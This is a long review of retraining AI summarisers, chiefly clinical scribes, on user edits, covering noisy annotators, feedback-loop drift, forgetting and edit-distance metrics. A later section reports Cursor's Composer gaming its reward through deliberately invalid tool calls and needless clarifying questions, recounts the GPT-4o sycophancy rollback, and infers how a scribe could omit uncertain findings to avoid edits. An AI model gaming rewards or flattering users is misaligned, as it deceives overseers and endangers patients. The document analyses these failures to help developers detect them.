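If the developer knows each user's error rate $e$, and users' mistakes on a yes-or-no question are independent, the best weight for a user's vote is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. A user who is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.4, so one user of the first kind can outvote five of the second.

Developers rarely know these error rates. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate them during fine-tuning, using only the labels and a record of who gave each one. For a question $x$ with $K$ possible answers, they assume that annotator $i$ chooses answer $a$ with probability

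$$r_i\,\pi(a \mid x) + (1-r_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and $r_i$, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's reliability. The formula treats each answer as either the model's prediction or a random guess. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together. If an annotator's answers fit no pattern that the model can learn, $r_i$ falls towards zero, and those answers stop influencing the model.

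The researchers tested this on real labels from crowd workers, using Flan-T5 models with 250 million and 780 million parameters. For a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, they combined labels from the 150 most accurate workers and the 150 least accurate. With one label per comment, as when each note has one editor, the smaller model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. When each comment kept all its labels, REALM reached 93.5% and majority voting 84.9%. On a related dataset of toxic comments, majority voting reached 66.6%, compared with 70.8% for training on every label without a vote. REALM made no real difference on another dataset, whose annotators were about equally accurate.

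Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated a reliable minority, with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, so nearly two-thirds of the labels were wrong. On a test with two possible answers, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the larger model's accuracy to 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while REALM kept it at 76%.

This result is impressive, but it may depend on what the model had learned beforehand. Under the formula alone, trusting the two bad annotators would fit these labels better, because they usually gave the same wrong answer. Flan-T5 had presumably already learned enough to favour the good annotator. A summariser that already tends to drop "focal" might instead favour the generalists and treat the specialists as unreliable.

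REALM also can't yet use edits directly, because it needs a fixed list of possible answers. A developer could turn each edit into a yes-or-no question, such as whether to keep a hedge, but REALM's reliability estimates are weakest for questions with only two answers. In the simulation with two bad annotators, it estimated the good one's reliability at 0.28 instead of 0.9, although it still ranked all three correctly. It also gives each person one reliability score per task, so a cardiologist who edits heart findings well and skin findings badly gets the same score for both.

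### Limiting each user's share

Limiting how many edits each person can contribute is simple and doesn't require estimating anyone's reliability. Suppose 1,000 users contribute ten edits each and another contributes 1,000. A cap of 20 edits per person would reduce that last user's share of the data from 9% to 0.2%. But if all 20 were on a rare subject with only 20 other edits, they would make up half the data on that subject, so the developer would also need a cap for each subject.

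Caps work best against a single hostile or eccentric user, and less well where one person can open many accounts. They don't filter out shared mistakes, because thousands of users can each make the same wrong change while staying under the limit. They also discard good edits from the most active users, though Jin and colleagues found that a model learned more from 1,268 users than from ten, which suggests that losing those edits may do little harm.

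Developers can also limit the damage during training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) trims some examples from the DPO loss and proves bounds on the harm that a fixed number of deliberately flipped labels can still do. The proofs cover only a simplified class of models. Trimming might also discard an unusual edit that is the only correction of a rare error.

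### Having experts check a sample

Expert review is the remedy most likely to expose a shared mistake, because the reviewer compares each edit with the source rather than with other users' edits. If experts check 200 randomly chosen edits and find 20 harmful ones, the true rate of harmful edits is probably between 6% and 15%. That range is precise enough to decide whether the level of random noise is acceptable.

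A random sample often misses rare problems. If one edit in a thousand is malicious, a random sample of 200 edits has only an 18% chance of including one. The developer would do better to group edits by the change they make, and review extra examples wherever many users make the same change and hardly anyone reverses it. The deletion of "possible" would then stand out. Edits that come mostly from one account, or that concern a subject few other users edit, also deserve a closer look.

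Reviewers need to see the source and know the subject, and they should not all share the users' habits. A panel of busy generalists might approve deleting "focal" for the same reason their colleagues deleted it.

Replacing the experts with a language model is cheaper but risky. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* compared pairs of revisions from real conversations, where the revision that used the user's feedback fixed a problem and the one without it did not. A strong model asked to choose the better answer picked the corrected one in only 34% to 54% of cases, depending on which model had written the revisions. These figures are uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and people agreed with its decisions only weakly on the real conversations. If the figures are roughly right, automatic review would often reject the corrections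 a developer most needs from users, which are those the model could not have made by itself.

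## Does repeated retraining make the model drift?

Most users change only a small part of a draft, so each round of retraining trains the model largely on its own writing. In the Abridge data that Yao and colleagues used, edits changed 6.17% of tokens. In the 960 notes with editing data from the two-month pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Users sometimes add much more than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians deleted about 5% of the tool's words across 248 notes but added 18,140 words. Roughly 70% of the resulting text was still the tool's.

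One round of retraining may do little harm, because the model was already likely to write the words that users left alone. Over many rounds, though, a small bias in what users change could build up.

### One error over many rounds

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the build-up works. Take one kind of error, such as stating a suspected diagnosis as certain, and suppose it appears in a share $p$ of drafts. Users fix it with probability $f$ when it is there and introduce it with probability $g$ when it is not. If the next model makes the error as often as the edited summaries do, then

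$$p_{\text{next}} = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

The first term counts the errors that users leave in and the second counts the ones they add. The rate stops changing when $p_{\text{next}} = p$, which happens at

$$p^* = \frac{g}{f+g}$$

The table starts with the error in 20% of drafts and sets $g = 0.02$.

| Share of errors users fix | Start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
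| $f = 0.30$ | 20% | 15.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% | about 6% |
| $f = 0.05$ | 20% | 20.6% | 22.6% | 24.4% | about 29% |

In the second row, users are more than twice as likely to fix the error when they see it as to introduce it into a correct draft. The error still spreads, because there are four times as many correct drafts as wrong ones. It spreads so slowly that a developer who compared each model only with the one before it could easily miss a rise of half a percentage point.

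The long-run error rate does not depend on the model's initial error rate. If the developer switched to a better model that made the error in 3% of drafts, retraining on edits from users with $f = 0.30$ would gradually bring the rate back up to 6%. Even users who fixed every error they saw could not get the rate below about 2%, because they would keep adding new ones. Retraining on edits therefore helps a poor model more than a good one, and can make a good one worse.

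The illustration assumes that the developer trains only on the latest edited summaries, that the new model copies their error rate exactly, and that the mix of sources stays the same. It also assumes that $f$ and $g$ never change, which is probably the least realistic assumption. Users who rarely see an error may stop looking for it. If $f$ fell from 0.30 to 0.10, the long-run rate would rise to about 17%. Nobody appears to have measured $f$ or $g$ for a summarisation tool.

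Misra and colleagues' theory, in which repeated rounds of editing bring a model closer to the ideal, does not rule any of this out. When a statement has only two versions, their balance equation holds for any $f$ and $g$, as long as the "ideal" model makes the error at the rate $g/(f+g)$.

### How much fresh data steadies a loop

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses loops in which a model influences the data used to train its successor. One example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Watch time may also depend on something the model cannot influence, such as the video's quality. Hardt proves that retraining can then lead the predictions to track quality, even if the model's own influence is much stronger. When the feedback is very strong,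 the proof assumes that the developer penalises large predictions or rescales them each round. The loop then recovers the right ranking of the videos but not necessarily their true watch times.

For language models, the equivalent of quality is fresh text from a reliable human source. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities with which that source chooses each next word, and $P_t$ the model's probabilities after $t$ rounds. If a share $s$ of each round's training data is fresh and the latest model wrote the rest, then

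$$P_{t+1} = sP^* + (1-s)P_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_t - P^* = (1-s)^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

If each round of retraining uses 10% fresh data, the gap between the model and the source shrinks to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds. Any fixed share above zero eventually closes the gap. A declining share also closes it if the sum of the shares grows without limit, as it does with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum stays finite and the gap never falls below half its original size.

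Keeping all the old data makes the gap shrink much more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller share of a growing pool. If a tenth of every addition is fresh, the gap after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.1}$, and reducing it to a tenth takes about ten billion rounds instead of 22. If half of every addition is fresh, the same reduction takes about a hundred rounds. A developer who never discards old edited summaries is therefore protected against sudden changes but will be very slow to remove an old fault.

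With no fresh data, Hardt's model stays where it started. This follows from the assumption that each new model perfectly fits an unlimited amount of training data. The results also require that the human source stays the same over time and that every relevant kind of context keeps appearing in the data. Real products don't fully meet any of these conditions.

It is tempting to count users' edits as the fresh data, and in a sense they are. The equation for the single error can be rearranged into the same form as Hardt's:

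$$p_{\text{next}} = (f+g)\,p^* + (1-f-g)\,p$$

Edits act like fresh data with a share of $f+g$, which is 32% in the first row of the table and 7% in the second. But they reflect the users' habits, which have an error rate of $p^*$, rather than the truth about the patients. Hardt's result then implies that the loop will stabilise, but it may do so at an error rate of 29%. To move it towards accurate summaries, a developer needs data that doesn't depend on those habits, such as summaries that people have written from scratch or checked against the source.

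### Models trained on their own output

No published experiment appears to have retrained a summariser on its users' edits for several rounds. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models only once, so their study doesn't show whether unsupported claims would build up over further rounds or users would remove them. The closest evidence comes from models trained on their own unedited output.

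He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeatedly retrained models on several kinds of clinical text. They trained the first model on real documents and each later one only on its predecessor's output. For discharge summaries, two physicians edited drafts from each of four generations, for the same 25 patients, until the drafts were acceptable. The physicians had to change 56.8% of the text in the first generation, 65.4% in the second, and an average of 87.6% in the third and fourth.

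These figures overstate the danger to a deployed scribe, because the physicians' corrections never went back into training and even the first model's drafts needed far more editing than those of any product clinicians would pay for. The experiment shows how the unedited share of the text can affect the model when nothing counteracts it.

Rare content disappears first, and sampling alone can explain why. If a finding appears in one out of 1,000 notes a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those notes, there is a 37% chance that the finding appears in none of them. In radiology reports from the fourth generation, He and colleagues found no mention of masses, nodules or fractures.

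A summariser always receives a real source, but this does not necessarily prevent drift. In another version of their experiment, He and colleagues gave every generation the same 9,781 real chest X-rays, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. The rate of false reassurance about dangerous conditions rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at around 20%, so the models got worse mainly by leaving things out. Because users often overlook omissions, they are unlikely to correct this kind of drift.

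Mixing in real reports helped, but less than Hardt's theory predicts. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real reports less well. For a small GPT-2 model, perplexity rose from about 5 to 212 after four generations without real data, but only to 8.2 when a quarter of each training set was real and to 6.2 when three-quarters was. With a quarter real data, the model could still predict real reports reasonably well, but the reports it wrote were no longer varied and used only 43 different words. Adding more synthetic reports instead of real ones raised perplexity.

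In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), an early one-round study of news summarisation, training on a model's own summaries gave worse results than training on the same number of human ones. But when the researchers kept only the 12.5% of the model's summaries that scored best against human-written ones, the new model beat one trained on the full set of human summaries. Choosing the summaries with Llama 3 instead worked no better than choosing at random.

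*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended that experiment to 15 rounds with a model of 135 million parameters. Each round, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human versions. Its word-overlap score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the selection, the score fluctuated around its starting point. This is reassuring about news summaries, though a word-overlap score would barely change if a summary lost a rare fact.

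Their theory explains the levelling off, though they prove it only for a simple statistical model, not for language models. Repeated retraining with a checker moves the model towards what the checker treats as correct. A stricter checker speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up. If the checker is slightly wrong, the model tends to improve at first and then stall or get worse, so good results from the first two or three rounds are weak evidence of how the tenth will turn out.

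The checker in the news experiments had access to the right answer, which users of a summarisation tool never have. But it could only accept or reject a summary, while a user can write the missing sentence. Feedback that misjudges the model's work can do worse than stall progress, as in the simulated shop where Kongsilp's models learned from polite customers and some stopped buying anything.

AI-written text can also influence later summaries without any retraining, because it stays in the patient's record and becomes part of the next source. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted synthetic AI notes into hospital records and found that they changed the summaries other models wrote. The summaries included tentative diagnoses from these notes that nothing else in the record supported, and standard quality measures did not detect this. The study tested only one round of this,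 so it doesn't show whether the effect grows with repetition. A filter that checks edits against the source would let these diagnoses through, as it would any other error in the record.

### Forgetting and replay

Yao and colleagues measured forgetting by testing their retrained summarisers on the original dataset of doctor-patient conversations. One of their scores measures how well the summarisers' output agrees with the human summaries on medical terms.

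| Model | ROUGE-1 | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on edits | 36.07 | 48.97 |
| Plain fine-tuning on edits | 34.27 | 46.45 |
| SALT, no replay | 34.79 | 47.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning with ordinary replay | 35.55 | 48.25 |
| SALT with SALT-style replay | 36.26 | 48.69 |

Replay adds a second term to the loss, so that the model also pays a price for getting worse at its earlier material:

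$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects old abilities more strongly. In ordinary replay, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the usual likelihood loss on old examples. Yao and colleagues' version turns the old examples into imitation edits and applies SALT to them. With this version, the ROUGE-1 score recovered fully and the medical-term score almost fully. Replay had also helped on the edited notes, so the developer did not have to choose between preserving old abilities and doing better on those notes.

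These losses came from one round of training on 70 notes. They might not add up over further rounds, because most of the damage may come from the first switch to a new kind of data. A developer can also stop them from accumulating by retraining the original model on all the stored edits each time, but this doesn't prevent drift. He and colleagues restarted from the original pretrained model in every generation, and the text still deteriorated because the faults were in the data.

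Replay doesn't necessarily require the old data, which matters to companies that have to delete transcripts. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate their own replay text before each new round of training. In one test, a tiny model learned four tasks in sequence, such as adding and sorting digits. It lost the earlier tasks under standard training but kept them all with self-generated replay. A billion-parameter version of Llama also learned a hardware design language with almost no loss on general knowledge tests. For Llama, the researchers penalised changes in the model's predictions on the replay text, measured by KL divergence (how far two sets of probabilities differ). Forgetting got worse when they substituted text from another source for Llama's original data and used ordinary next-word training on it.

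A very small model that had already trained on an enormous amount of English could not learn Spanish well without losing some of its English, because it had no spare capacity. Low learning rates, which make each update smaller, reduced forgetting but required many more updates. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights, learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found severe forgetting with LoRA. Replaying text similar to the original training data cut forgetting to about a third, and adding a light penalty for moving away from the old model cut it to less than a seventh, with no loss of new learning.

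*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text also improved performance on the new task. In the best case, the improvement matched what doubling the data would have achieved. The paper also cites evidence that a stable average score can hide a lot of forgetting on individual examples. A scribe could therefore keep its overall score while getting worse at one uncommon type of visit.

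Self-generated replay is a poor remedy for drift because it preserves the model as it was just before the latest round, including any faults it had picked up by then. In Hardt's terms, the replayed text belongs to the model's share of the data, not the fresh share. Old summaries written by people protect against both problems, if the developer still has them and is still allowed to use them.

### When the editors change

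In the illustration, $f$ and $g$ are averages over everyone who edits, so a change in the mix of users can change the loop's direction even if no individual user changes.

Heavy editors already have a disproportionate influence. In the two-month pilot, physicians' personal averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. If the physicians at those extremes each edited 100 notes of 300 words, the heavier editor would account for about 97% of the changed words. Plain fine-tuning also uses the lighter editor's notes, but these mostly repeat what the model already writes. The median was 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) and 8.3% in family practice, so the shared model could shift towards the otolaryngologists' habits even though family doctors changed little. The pilot measured editing and did not retrain a model, so this shift is a prediction.

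People who don't use the tool contribute no edits. In the emergency department study, 9 of the 40 consultants and 11 of the 23 trainees who were offered the scribe used it, and the trainees produced 74.6% of the notes. A model retrained on those notes would learn mainly from the less experienced doctors. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often either edit extensively or use the tool only for sections they consider reliable. When clinicians use it only for those sections, the weakest sections get few corrections, so retraining improves them least.

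Dissatisfied users may also leave. Suppose half the users fix a certain error 50% of the time and the other half fix it 10% of the time. The average correction rate is 30% and, with $g = 0.02$, the error settles at about 6% of drafts. If the careful half get tired of correcting the tool and stop using it, the average drops to 10% and the error rises towards 17%. This is plausible, but none of these studies checked how users who gave up on a tool had edited.

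The remaining users may come to like what the tool writes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled this mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users choose their favourites from a generative model's outputs, the model trains on those choices, and users' tastes move a little towards its new average output. If the model trains only on those choices, any type of output with a large enough head start takes over completely. In a test with an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead.

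Repeatedly selecting favourites was enough to cause the takeover, and changing tastes were not the main cause. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way each round, and when the researchers varied that rate, the takeover happened in much the same way. The simulated users chose between whole outputs, whereas an editor can put back something the model has stopped writing. There is some evidence that users adapt, as Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which AI assistance changed the tone and vocabulary of people's writing, and even their opinions. No one has tested whether clinicians gradually stop correcting a scribe's style because they have got used to it.

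Reference data prevented the takeover in this experiment too. When 90% of each training set came from the original images, both groups of simulated users ended up with nearly equal numbers of every type. At the experiment's settings, however, the accompanying proof guarantees a single stable outcome only if user-selected outputs make up less than about one example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are worst cases and that much larger shares work in practice, so a developer would have to find a safe share by testing. The reference summaries would also have to come from people whose writing the tool hasn't already influenced, and such people will be harder to find as more clinicians start from an AI draft.

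## Do fewer edits mean better summaries?

Developers often train a tool to reduce edit distance, then treat the reduction as evidence that the training worked. Misra and colleagues did both in their simulations. Kang and Zhang's company, Knowtex, makes a clinical scribe that learns from clinicians' corrections. In *KnowBench* (2026), they go further and describe the benchmark metric, the training signal and the product's outcome as "the same quantity observed at different timescales".

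The number of edits depends on how users edit as well as on how good the draft is, and a model can lower it without writing better summaries. Counting edits is still attractive because it takes almost no effort, it covers every note, and the editor is usually the person responsible for the text.

### What edit distance counts

*AI in Clinical Practice* (Lee, Yazdany and Platt, 2026), slides from a US National Academies workshop, includes a case from the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany. A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and they decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting this means changing one word. The table compares that edit with other things that could happen to a 200-word draft.

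| What the doctor does | Words edited | Share of the draft | Medical importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" | 1 | 0.5% | High |
| Changes "prednisone 50 mg" to "prednisone 5 mg" | 1 | 0.5% | High |
| Writes out "pt" as "patient" ten times | 10 | 5% | None |
| Swaps two 40-word paragraphs | up to 80 | up to 40% | Usually none |
| Signs a draft that leaves out an allergy | 0 | 0% | High |
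| Signs "Medication changes discussed" as it stands | 0 | 0% | Depends on what the next reader needs |

Counting changed characters instead of words can still make a serious error look minor. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* used as its primary outcome the percentage edited, which is the number of changed characters divided by the length of the longer text. Correcting a tenfold overdose of prednisone in a 1,200-character note counts as an edit of less than 0.1% on that measure.

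The last row of the table matters most for training. If "Decrease prednisone to 5 mg daily" is wrong, a doctor who spots the mistake will change it. Doctors make few edits to "Medication changes discussed" because it is almost never wrong, but the next reader learns almost nothing from it.

A draft can also be specific and still leave out something that nobody adds back. Yazdany compares two plans. The one from before the scribe explained why she wanted to reduce a patient's steroids and what to do if side effects returned, but the later one only lists the instructions. A doctor could sign the list unchanged because every line is true. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's version of this section, because writing it is part of how she thinks a case through. A tool that compared its draft with her final text would record a very large edit, even if the draft was accurate.

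Heavy editing doesn't prove that a draft was bad. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes that an AI system had written after simulated consultations. Many of their edits shortened the text or cut the reasons given for a diagnosis. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. A model trained to avoid such edits would write shorter notes, but there is no sign that patients would get better care.

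The average edit rate also depends on who is editing. In the two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the median share of words changed was much higher in paediatrics (22.4%) than in family practice. If a vendor signed up many paediatricians, its average edit rate would probably rise even with the same model.

Some hospitals are looking for measures that are more sensitive to medical content. *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Yazdany co-wrote, uses lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances to measure changes in wording, meaning and medical content. Jeong and colleagues describe these distances as coarse proxies that can help track whether clinicially meaningful edits are being made but don't describe the content that changed.

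The tacrolimus correction shows why a hospital might want all three measures and why they might still miss something. The lexical distance is only one word. Software that measures meaning often places opposites close together, because words like "continue" and "stop" appear in similar sentences. A clinical measure that only lists the drugs in each version would show no change, because tacrolimus appears in both. It would also have to record whether the patient should take the drug. These scores are probably most useful for choosing which notes people should inspect.

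### When a fall in edits is bad news

Suppose again that a share $e$ of the draft's statements are wrong and that users catch a share $d$ of those. Then

$$\text{errors corrected} = ed \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{errors left in the signed note} = e(1-d)$$

The developer sees the first number, but the patient has to live with the second. The table uses made-up values.

| Situation | Wrong statements in the draft | Share caught | Corrections per 100 statements | Errors left per 100 statements |
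|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Better model, equally careful users | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Same model, less careful users | 5% | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Better model, much less careful users | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Corrections fall by half in both the second and third rows, but the number of errors that reach the record halves in one and rises by 75% in the other. The last row has by far the fewest corrections, yet the signed notes are no better than before.

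That last case is quite plausible, because a better model gives users less reason to check. In an interview with Medical Economics (2026), Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubted that anyone who had just seen 49 perfect notes would read the fiftieth attentively. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

The largest published figure of this kind comes from Knowtex. For a draft $g$ and a signed note $f$, Kang and Zhang define "effort reduction" as

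$$ER(g,f) = \frac{|R(g,f)|}{|g|}$$

where $|R(g,f)|$ is the number of the draft's tokens that the clinician kept and $|g|$ is the length of the draft. Across more than a million signed notes in 13 specialties, the figure was 97.99%, or at least 95.7% if formatting changes count as edits. In a 300-token draft, 97.99% means that the clinician changed about six tokens. They could be six commas or six doses.

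The formula also ignores anything the clinician adds. A one-line draft scores 100% if the doctor keeps the line and writes the other 300 words. Padding also raises the score. If a doctor changes ten words of a 200-word draft, the score is 95%, but if the draft has another 100 words of boilerplate that the doctor leaves unchanged, the score rises to 96.7%.

Kang and Zhang openly acknowledge most of this. They write that acceptance doesn't show that a summary is correct, and that their figure can't separate clinicians' approval of medical content from their indifference to template text. Their protocol requires a measure of completeness, which would show that the one-line draft is incomplete, but they don't report its value. They also propose comparing the words kept with the time spent reviewing, since a high score with almost no review time would suggest that people are signing without reading.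 They don't report that comparison either.

Retention can be high even when many notes are faulty, because one wrong line makes a note faulty. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from recorded consultations and scripted scenarios, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The failures included invented patient identities and, for telephone consultations, physical examinations that could not have taken place.

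Researchers sometimes read too much into a fall in revisions. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that average revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians who started using an AI writing assistant and from 1.27 to 1.23 in the control group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless treats the fall among AI users as a sign that the assistant did not harm the documentation, but users would also revise less if they read less carefully.

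Fewer edits don't even guarantee that users save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content of AI-drafted reports in 24 cases, but reported no significant time savings. They were still responsible for the reports, so they had to check everything, including the parts they didn't change.

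### How Cursor's model gamed its reward

Edit distance becomes even less reliable when a developer trains a model to reduce it, because the model may learn to game the reward, raising its measured score without doing the task better. The clearest example from a live product is Composer, the coding model that Cursor retrains on users' reactions. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad scores.

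Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

Suppose a model gains 1 point for success and loses 1 point for failure, and a task has a 30% chance of success. Trying the task scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average, while a broken call scores 0, so training favours the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, trying the task becomes the better choice again.

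The other trick was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Without intervention, Composer's rate of code edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

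Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes gaming the reward harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that games the reward gets a higher score. Real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempt works like a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

The argument is reasonable for a coding tool, but it depends mostly on whether the "if" condition holds. Both tricks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor discovered the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, not from a user's complaint. Its modest gains from live training show that a company can manage these problems if it tracks the model's behaviour as well as its scores.

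### What gaming would look like in a summary

Nobody appears to have documented these tricks in a summarisation tool trained on edits, so the parallels here are inferences.

The closest parallel to the clarifying question is leaving out whatever might be wrong. Suppose the model is unsure about a statement of $k$ words. If it includes the statement, there is a chance $e$ that it is wrong and a chance $d$ that the user catches and deletes it, so the expected edit cost is $edk$. If it leaves the statement out, there is a chance $m$ that a user who wants it there notices the gap and types it in, at a cost of $mk$. Leaving it out is cheaper whenever

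$$m < ed$$

Suppose a patient mentions an allergy indistinctly. If the model is right about it nine times in ten and users catch 80% of wrong statements, $ed$ is 8%. Training to minimise edits would favour omitting the allergy if fewer than 8% of users would notice and restore it. Most doctors would much rather see it in the draft, marked for checking. A measure like Knowtex's doesn't count additions, so the score doesn't fall even when a doctor notices the omission and types the allergy in.

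Discarded drafts could create a loophole like the one broken tool calls created for Cursor. Kang and Zhang's figure includes only notes that clinicians signed. If a developer also trains only on signed notes, the model is never penalised for a draft so poor that the doctor throws it away and starts again. Counting such a draft as completely rewritten would close the loophole, much as Cursor's fix did.

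Summaries may also need fewer edits because they repeat old text. Knowtex's scribe uses the note from the patient's previous visit when it drafts the next one, and Kang and Zhang acknowledge that some of the text clinicians keep is carried forward. Doctors have already signed that text and may not read it closely again. Training that rewards kept words would therefore favour repeating a patient's old history, whether or not it is still true.

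Jackson and colleagues' defence is much weaker for summaries. A programmer who asks for code and gets a question notices immediately, but a doctor who never sees an allergy because the summary left it out won't know to complain, and that silence looks like approval.

### Training on what users like

Users can also reward a model for the wrong thing even when they see exactly what it does. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

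OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The ratings therefore contributed to the problem, but the company did not present them as its only cause.

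OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision. The release finished on 25 April. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

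The A/B test could not have been much of a safeguard, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model had been learning from what users liked. A developer makes the same mistake by training a scribe to reduce edits and then confirming that edits have fallen.

Liu and colleagues later found a similar problem in recorded chats. Requests that led users to praise the answer were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. In some examples the researchers read, users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. The researchers also trained a small model, Vicuna, towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. Its score on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3, depending on which collection of chats they used. Mistral, which started from a much lower score, stayed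 about the same with one collection and improved with the other. At Meta, as described earlier, training a chatbot to earn more hearts did so but made it less helpful.

An edit may simply correct an error, as when a doctor fixes a dose, but some users have an interest in how a summary describes them. A meeting organiser may make no edits to a recap that makes them sound decisive and their promises sound vague. If organisers do most of the editing, a model could learn to write such recaps without anyone asking for them. This too is an inference, but it assumes only that people tend to prefer flattering accounts of themselves.

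### Does user feedback help at all?

The problems described so far come from badly designed rewards. Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn much from users' reactions. They are arguing about complaints in chats, not edits, but the central question is how to tell whether a model has improved, and developers who retrain on edits face it too.

Liu and colleagues took conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer twice, once from the original request alone and once with the user's complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set of answers. If complaints are useful, the second set should produce better models. The table shows the results for conversations from WildChat. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which is longer and harder.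 Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint not used | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Retraining with the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of the three retrained scores on WildBench, the harder test, where Vicuna scored lower than before retraining. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, since training on that model's answers to random requests worked as well or better on WildBench. With conversations from LMSYS, another collection, the complaints made no difference to Mistral's MT-Bench score.

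Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Their feedback detector may also have added noise. In conversations that people had labelled completely, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, blames the evaluation instead. Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The paper argues that such judges overlook exactly the improvements that users' feedback makes possible.

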